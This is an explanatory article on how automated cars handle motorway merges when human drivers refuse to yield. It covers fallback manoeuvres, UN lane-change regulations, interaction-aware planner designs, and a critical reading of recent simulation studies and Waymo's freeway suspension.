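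After that, the car can wait for a driver who yields or for traffic to thin out. It could also follow its lane to an exit, if there is one, or ask a person to take over. If the column stops, the car is no longer slower than the traffic it needs to join, but the gaps will probably be shorter. If drivers keep 10 m gaps at 4.4 m/s and close up by one second's travel (4.4 m) when they stop, 5.6 m remains. A 4.7 m car would have less than half a metre at each end and no room to steer in.

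The remaining option is a forced merge, in which the merging vehicle moves in anyway and makes the next driver brake. The repeated refusals to yield suggest that the next driver may not brake willingly.

### Traffic behind in the merging lane

The fallback also affects the drivers following the merging car. If a car 10 m behind kept its speed during the gentle manoeuvre, it would hit the merging car in under seven seconds. The driver behind has plenty of time to react, but may be looking sideways for a gap and not expect the car in front to slow down.

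Each refusal to yield also delays the cars behind the merging car. When the merging car falls back by 11.4 m, a driver who keeps the same distance behind it also loses 2.6 seconds. If the merging car stops for 30 seconds and another car arrives every 6 seconds, five cars will queue behind it. At about 7 m per car, they take up 35 m of the lane, and those cars may also have to merge from rest.

The driver behind the automated car may merge first and take the intended gap behind the host vehicle. The automated car therefore has to track the vehicle behind it in its own lane as well as those in the target lane.

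### What the rules require

United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has several requirements for lane changes that do not go to plan:

- The system may begin the procedure only if there is enough free space or it expects space to become available shortly.
- It may abandon the lane change if necessary. It must then steer back into the original lane if traffic allows, and must end up in a single lane.
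- If stopped traffic leaves the car between two lanes, it should finish the lane change or return at the next opportunity.
- The car may not brake harder than 2 m/s² during the procedure, except when a collision is imminent. The system must take its own braking into account when it checks the distance to the vehicle behind.
- If the vehicle behind has too little headway after the lane change, the system must not brake harder for at least 2 seconds, with some exceptions.

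The regulation does not require the car to merge behind the host vehicle, but if it does, it must still keep at least one second ahead of the vehicle behind it. In a 10 m gap, this leaves only 0.9 m in front of a 4.7 m car, while the regulation's normal following distance at this speed is about 5.1 m. The next driver would therefore have to make room, even though the host vehicle has gone ahead.

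The regulation also affects how late the car can decide. If the system knows in advance that an event will prevent it from continuing, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the event. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds for a response before it starts to stop. If the end of the lane counts as such an event, a car travelling at 4.4 m/s must make the request with about 46 m left, or slightly less if it has already slowed down. The system should also avoid changing lanes during the handover. A fallback that starts at the 51 m limit would still be under way during the handover, so a car under these rules should start earlier.

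If the driver does not respond, the car stops with its hazard lights on and does not move off again without manual input. A car that nobody lets in could therefore remain at the end of the lane even after a gap opens.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver-assistance systems, which the driver must supervise. The 2024 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the system to aim to detect when its lane merges into another and keep the car under safe control. If the system suppresses a lane change, it must inform the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. It must normally signal for at least 3 seconds before moving across, and may take more than 7 seconds to start moving across only where national traffic rules allow this. The gentle fallback takes 8.3 seconds before the car is ready to move across, so a system that treated it as part of the same lane change would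 need that exception.

Regulators have since adopted a series of amendments that extends these rules to manoeuvres the system starts itself, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a UN working party adopted a draft of a further series in 2026, although Norway's representative was concerned that it could bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. The difference between assistance and automation matters when a lane change fails, because a supervising driver can decide at once whether to brake, wait or wave to the next driver, while an automated system has to follow the fallback its developers programmed.

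## Planners that predict or test whether the host vehicle will yield

A merging car that could predict which drivers would make room would seldom need to slow down and merge behind one who refuses. Developers have tried to build this ability into interaction-aware planners, which predict how other drivers will respond to the car's own movements. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, August 2026) divides planning software into four designs, which differ mainly in what they assume about the host driver.

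### Predict first, then plan

The simplest planner predicts where the host vehicle will go and then searches for a path that avoids it. The prediction does not depend on what the merging car is about to do, so the planner assumes that the host driver will not react to the merge.

Newer versions predict several possible movements and give each a probability. Suppose the software estimates a 60 percent chance that the host vehicle will hold its speed, in which case moving across would cause a collision, and a 40 percent chance that it will drop back. A planner limited to a 5 percent risk of collision has to wait. It will probably have to wait again a second later, because a car that only drives alongside gives the host driver little reason to make room. This repeated waiting is how the frozen robot problem arises at a merge.

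Some planners prepare a separate path for each movement the host vehicle might make, and all the paths share the same first few moments. The car can then start its approach before the host driver's intention is clear, but these planners do not account for how the approach might affect that intention.

If the host driver refuses to yield, this design usually keeps the car out of the gap, but the car uses up some of its lane. The bigger loss is with drivers who would have yielded if the car had shown that it was trying to merge.

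### Predict a response to each movement

The second design considers many possible movements for the car and predicts how the host driver would respond to each. The software may predict that the driver will hold speed if the car stays in its lane and brake if the car moves across. Moving across then looks safe even when the present gap is too small.

Mustafa and colleagues warn that a planner can be too aggressive if it treats the merging car as the leader and relies on other drivers to avoid a collision. If a driver refuses to yield, the error becomes apparent only once the merging car is partly in the target lane.

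Training data can also make a planner too optimistic that the host vehicle will yield. Suppose researchers record 100 encounters in which half of the host drivers are willing to yield. Human drivers are fairly good at judging this, so they merge ahead of 45 of the willing drivers and only 5 of the unwilling ones. Of the drivers they merged ahead of, 90 percent were willing, but a car that merged without judging the driver first would meet a willing one only half the time. A planner can correct some of this error by using the host vehicle's recent movements, but only if they reveal what the driver intends.

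Planning only for the host driver's most likely response is also risky. If the driver has an 80 percent chance of yielding, the planner will treat the merge as safe despite the 20 percent chance that the driver won't yield.

### Solve a game

Game-solving planners assume that the host driver also chooses between actions and prefers the one with the better result. The table gives invented payoffs for a merge, with the merging car's payoff first in each cell.

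| | Host vehicle slows down | Host vehicle speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car enters | 1 and 0.6 | 0 and 0 |
| Merging car slows down | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. This game has two, so it does not determine which vehicle goes first. In one, the car enters and the host vehicle slows down; in the other, the car slows down and the host vehicle speeds up.

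The software can choose between entering and slowing down by estimating the probability y that the host vehicle will slow down. Entering is worth y on average and slowing down is worth 0.5 − 0.2y, so entering is better if y is above 0.42. This threshold assumes that the designer assigns a value of 0 to the worst outcome for the merging car, in which both vehicles go for the same space. If the designer assigns −10 instead, y has to be above 0.94.

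Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, estimate the host driver's payoffs during the merge. Their model represents driving style as a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the driver values efficiency over comfort. The software starts with an estimate of 0.5 for this number. If the game predicts that the host driver will accelerate and the driver does not, the software lowers the upper limit of the range. If the game predicts that the driver will yield and the driver accelerates, it raises the lower limit. The software then takes the middle of the new range as its estimate.

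The method does not require perfectly rational drivers, because the model lets both sides shift gradually towards whichever choice gives the better outcome. However, Liu and colleagues assume that a driver's style stays the same and that the host vehicle stays in its lane. A driver who begins to yield and then changes their mind violates the first assumption. The early slowdown lowers the upper limit on the estimate, and later acceleration cannot raise the estimate above that limit unless the software restarts it.

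A game-theoretic model also does not account well for a driver who refuses to yield out of irritation or principle when yielding has the higher payoff. The software can raise its estimate of the driver's aggressiveness, but it may do so too late.

### Move slightly and watch the response

The fourth design treats the host driver's willingness to yield as unknown and uses the merging car's movements to test it. Engineers call this dual control because each movement both brings the car closer to its goal and provides information about the host driver.

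Suppose that half of all host drivers are willing to yield. When the car edges towards the lane marking, 80 percent of the willing drivers slow down within two seconds, as do 10 percent of the unwilling ones, perhaps for some other reason. If the driver slows down, the probability that they are willing rises from 50 percent to 89 percent:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

If the driver does not slow down, the estimated probability that they will yield falls to 18 percent. A planner that needed 94 percent, as in the game above, would have to test again. Two slowdowns would raise the probability to 98 percent if the responses were independent. At 4.4 m/s, each two-second test uses about 9 m of the merging lane.

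If the host driver consistently refuses to yield, the main drawback is this lost distance. The design is more likely to fail with a driver who slows down for the first test but closes the gap later. Repeated small movements can also look like hesitation, and in Siebinga and colleagues' driver model, a host driver may speed up again once the merging car seems to be holding back.

Woo and colleagues use the indicator as a simple test of whether the host vehicle will yield. Their car approaches its chosen gap, signals and waits up to 5 seconds for the driver behind the gap to yield. If the driver does not, the car tries a gap further back.

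### The August 2026 comparison

Mustafa and colleagues combined predicted responses with probing in one planner. It repeats these steps as it drives:

1. It makes many random variations of its current plan for steering and acceleration.
2. It groups similar variations and picks one from each group to represent the rest.
3. For each of these, a prediction model called SMART generates several possible responses from the surrounding vehicles. SMART learns from recorded traffic and predicts movements one step at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Each step takes account of where the merging car would be by then.
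4. The planner weights the responses by their likelihood and calculates the probability of a collision.
5. It gives each plan a cost for leaving the desired path, for driving at the wrong speed and for collision risk, with a large extra penalty if the risk exceeds a limit.
6. It averages the plans, giving the cheaper ones more weight, carries out the first step and starts again.

The weight of a plan with cost S in this average is proportional to:

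e^(−(S − S_min) / β)

Here S_min is the cost of the lowest-cost plan, and β sets how sharply a plan's weight falls as its cost rises. If β is 1, a plan with a cost of S_min + 2 gets about 14 percent of the weight of the lowest-cost plan.

The planner has no separate reward for gathering information. If the merging car waits, the host vehicle's predicted positions remain spread between yielding and holding speed, so any later merge carries some risk. If the car edges across and SMART predicts a clear response, the positions cluster and the estimated risk falls. The planner may therefore choose to probe rather than wait.

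The weighting may make the planner overconfident, though, because the planner samples responses from SMART according to their likelihood and then weights them by likelihood again. If SMART gives yielding a 70 percent chance, about seven out of ten sampled responses will show yielding. Weighting those by 0.7 and the others by 0.3 raises yielding's share of the total weight to 84 percent.

The researchers tested the planner in nuPlan, a driving simulator, with 20 runs per scenario. They used MR-IDM, a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, to vary the simulated drivers from cooperative to non-cooperative. They also built four simpler planners for comparison, none of which solved a game. All four used SMART and the same method of choosing a path, so the differences should come from how each planner used the predictions.

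In one scenario, the car merged into an occupied adjacent lane. In the other, it merged from an on-ramp as another vehicle approached. The table lists the distances between the car and the other vehicle after the merge.

| Planner | Adjacent lane: merged | Time | Distance | On-ramp: collided | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New planner, with probing | 75% | 11.8 s | 5.9 m | 0% | 8.3 s | 7.0 m |
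| Predicts first, then plans | 37.5% | 13.0 s | 9.2 m | 10% | 11.5 s | 14.8 m |
| Predicts responses only to its previous plan | 56.25% | 12.5 s | 6.4 m | 25% | 7.8 s | 7.1 m |
| Predicts only the likeliest response to each plan | 62.5% | 12.5 s | 6.3 m | 20% | 7.5 s | 7.7 m |
| Predicts several responses, with fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 12.3 s | 6.5 m | 15% | 9.1 s | 7.8 m |

The results are consistent with how the planners were designed. The planner that predicted first merged least often and was the slowest on the ramp, while the two fastest had the most collisions. In one on-ramp run with a non-cooperative driver, two of the planners that predicted responses overestimated the chance that the driver would yield and collided. The new planner waited until the lane was safe.

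The merge rates come from few runs, however. Rates such as 37.5 and 56.25 percent are impossible with 20 runs but fit 16, which would mean that the new planner merged 12 times and the others between 6 and 10 times each. The new planner would then lead the next best by only two merges. Even the largest difference, 12 merges compared with 6, gives a p-value of about 0.07 in Fisher's exact test, which treats the runs as independent.

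The collision rates are consistent with 20 runs per planner. A planner with no collisions in 20 runs could have a true collision rate of up to about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Its result is only just significantly different from the worst planner's five collisions (p = 0.047), and not significantly different from the two collisions of the planner that predicted first.

The tables also don't show whether the new planner had any collisions in the adjacent-lane scenario, for which they give only merge rates, or how often it failed to merge from the ramp, for which they give only collision rates. They also don't show how many of its failed merges involved drivers who were unwilling to yield. In those cases, not merging may have been the right decision.

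### Safe planners that fail to merge

Two other studies from 2026 measured both safety and progress. Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi (2026), in *Multi-Player, Multi-Strategy Quantum Game Model*, compared several planners in thousands of simulated merges. Their earlier planner, COR-MP, had the fewest collisions but also the lowest success rate, because it put so much weight on safety that the car often got stuck in the merging lane.

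The new planner had the highest success rate. It first looks for an action that is best whatever the host driver does, and then for a single Nash equilibrium. If neither exists, or if there are several equilibria, it calculates probabilities using mathematics from quantum mechanics, which can link the two drivers' choices. The calculation does not need a quantum computer.

With the published settings for two vehicles, this calculation always assigns a probability of 1 to the outcome in which the merging car enters and the host vehicle accelerates. Slowing down then has an expected value of zero, so the merging car enters if entering has any positive value. In this case, the quantum step appears to work as a fixed rule to enter when the game is undecided, rather than as an estimate of what a particular driver will do.

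The simulated host drivers in these merges sped up or slowed down with equal probability, regardless of what the merging car did. The test therefore shows how the planners handle unpredictable drivers, but not whether they can get a driver to yield.

Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, trained several connected automated vehicles to cooperate at an on-ramp. The vehicles learned by trial and error, with rewards for speed and safe following distances, and penalties for collisions and late merging. The researchers tested the method in 300 simulated runs at each traffic density. A run succeeded only if every vehicle that started on the ramp merged and no vehicle crashed.

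| Method and traffic | Succeeded | Crashed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARGO, light traffic | 88.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| CARGO, medium traffic | 50.7% | 2.7% | 46.7% |
| CARGO, dense traffic | 31.0% | 4.7% | 64.3% |
| Model predictive control, dense traffic | 18.7% | 45.0% | 36.3% |
| MAACKTR (another learning method), dense traffic | 11.3% | 73.0% | 15.7% |

CARGO had the highest success rate and the lowest crash rate of the eight methods at every density. In dense traffic, however, nearly two-thirds of its runs ended without a crash but with at least one vehicle unmerged. The other two methods in the table left fewer runs unfinished, mainly because they crashed far more often.

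Individual vehicles succeeded more often than the 31 percent suggests. If their outcomes were independent, a success rate of 75 to 79 percent per vehicle would give the same 31 percent with four or five vehicles on the ramp.

"Dense" also means something different here than in Goto and Eder's column. Teng and colleagues started four or five vehicles on about 220 m of each road, at 20 to 30 m/s. Merging was difficult largely because the merging section was only 100 m long, which a car at 25 m/s covers in 4 seconds. The test is therefore weak evidence about slow traffic, where the gaps are much shorter but there is more time to negotiate.

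### Twenty human drivers and an interaction-aware planner

Scarì and colleagues tested a well-known planner, developed by Sadigh and others, with human drivers. The planner predicts how a person will respond to the car's movements and chooses the plan with the best expected result. Sadigh's team had tested it with eight people, who watched the road from above.

Scarì's 20 volunteers took part in pairs, each wearing a virtual-reality headset and using a steering wheel and pedals. They drove either on the motorway or on the ramp, with a speed limit of 80 km/h, and gained control at the start of the merging lane. The other car was automated in half of the 40 main trials, but the researchers told the volunteers that they would only meet each other.

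About 3 percent of the trials with the automated car ended in a collision (11 collisions), compared with about 1 percent of those between two people (3 collisions). The difference was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that the planner was as safe as a human driver. If every trial were independent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance only about 6 percent of the time.

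In most trials, the merging car went in behind the car on the motorway. When the automated car was merging, it got in front about as often as human drivers did. When it was on the motorway, people merged ahead of it less often than ahead of a human driver (p = 0.024).

By these outcomes, the planner did fairly well. But volunteers spent significantly more time looking at the automated car, which the researchers interpret as extra mental effort. They also reported how safe they felt by pressing buttons on the steering wheel, and generally felt less safe with the automated car, particularly when they were the ones merging.

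Afterwards, 13 of the 20 said that cars of different colours had behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as aggressive or hard to predict. One complained of "abrupt speed changes". Seven of the 13 said they had become more cautious around such cars, while five had taken the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. A planner that drives unpredictably may therefore cause some drivers to refuse to yield.

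The simulator had no mirrors, so volunteers had to turn their heads to check for the other car, and some found the headset tiring. The researchers also adjusted the planner to work in their simulator. The results may not apply to other planners, or even to a better-tuned version of this one.

### What happens to the gap check

All of these planners still need a large enough gap, but the software checks the gap it predicts for the moment the merging vehicle enters, rather than the current gap.

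In the earlier example from Goto and Eder's column, a host driver who brakes at 0.5 m/s² widens the gap from 10 m to the required 12.9 m in 3.4 seconds. A planner using an ordinary gap rule would start the six-second lane change then. But a 1.8 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane takes about 1.5 seconds to reach the lane marking, so a planner that predicted the host driver would keep braking could start 1.5 seconds earlier, when the gap was 11 m. This would save about 6 m of the merging lane. If the host driver stopped braking after two seconds, the merging car would have to turn back before crossing the marking.

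The saving is small because the host driver has already begun to yield. Prediction is more useful earlier, when the software must choose which driver to approach and judge whether a small movement might persuade that driver to make room.

These planners also use thresholds. Mustafa and colleagues add a large penalty when the predicted probability of a collision exceeds a limit. Woo and colleagues consider a gap only if their model gives at least a 50 percent chance that a human driver would choose it. In game-theoretic planners, the payoffs determine how likely the host vehicle must be to yield before the car enters the gap. If a cautious planner predicts that the driver will probably not yield, it has to require a gap that is safe without the driver's help, which is the original gap rule.

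A planner's measure of safety can also be weaker than a good gap check. Woo and colleagues use a "margin to collision", which amounts to:

margin = (distance between vehicles + stopping distance of vehicle in front) / stopping distance of vehicle behind

They treat a value below 1 as a collision risk, and none of their simulated merges fell below it. But when both vehicles travel at the same speed, any gap between them gives a value above 1, because the formula leaves out the driver's reaction time. At 5 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s², a 2 m gap gives a value of about 2.3, yet a driver who took one second to react would still hit the car in front if it braked that hard.

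A check that does not depend on the prediction therefore makes sense. The planner can decide which gap to aim for and when to approach, while the check repeatedly confirms throughout the merge that the car fits and that the host driver has time to brake.

### How well simulated drivers stand in for real ones

Most of the evidence for these planners comes from simulated host drivers, whose behaviour limits what each test can show.

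| Study | Simulated host driver | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | Follows MR-IDM, with cooperativeness varied between runs | Drivers who change their minds during a merge |
| Essalmi and colleagues | Accelerates or slows down at random | Any response to the merging car |
| Teng and colleagues | Follows standard rules for speed and lane changes, with 5 percent random variation | Irritation, inattention and deliberate refusal |
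| Woo and colleagues | Yields no more than 4 seconds after the indicator comes on | Drivers who never yield |

In Woo and colleagues' simulation, every merge succeeded in more than 100 scenarios, including a separate test with aggressive drivers. But the car waited up to 5 seconds for a driver to yield, and the most reluctant driver took only 4 seconds to do so. The success rate therefore does not measure how the car would perform in a column where nobody makes room.

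Scarì and colleagues distinguish two common ways of simulating other drivers. Replaying recorded traffic gives realistic movements, but the recorded cars cannot respond to the merging car. Driver models respond to it, but simple ones are known to misrepresent how people drive. Neither method can show whether a person would find the merging car confusing or threatening.

A planner can also do well in simulation because the simulated drivers follow the same formula it uses to predict them, so it only has to estimate the formula's parameters. Mustafa and colleagues' test is more demanding in this respect, because SMART learned from recorded traffic while the simulated drivers followed MR-IDM.

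Language models may be better stand-ins for human drivers. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) put OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither specially trained for the task, in control of cars in a simplified merge and compared them with pairs of human drivers. But the merge involved no steering and neither car had priority, so even a close match would not show how a motorway driver with the right of way would behave.

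### Evidence from the road

*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) reports the closest thing to a physical test of a probing planner, with 12 trials of each method using small model cars on a track. In each trial, one of the two cars in the target lane was "friendly". A person controlled its following distance by hand and enlarged the gap only if the merging car tried to enter there. This made the test useful because the planner's own driver model did not determine when the car yielded. But the person was following instructions, and every trial included a willing driver for the planner to find.

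None of these studies tested a planner on a public road with host drivers who were free to refuse to yield. The road tests of automated lane changes near Nashville and in France did not do this either, because the car behind was driven by a member of the research team or ran on adaptive cruise control.

Robotaxis may not be a better source of evidence. Waymo had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), but it stopped freeway rides everywhere after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026.

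The reported reasons for Waymo's freeway suspension were unrelated to merging. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) says the regulator cited repeated entries into active construction zones. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

A recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes similar problems earlier in the year. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. These failures to recognise or respect a closure are not evidence about whether human drivers make room for an automated car. Reports of this kind would also tend to miss ordinary failed merges, in which the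 car waits at the end of its lane or misses its route without hitting anything.
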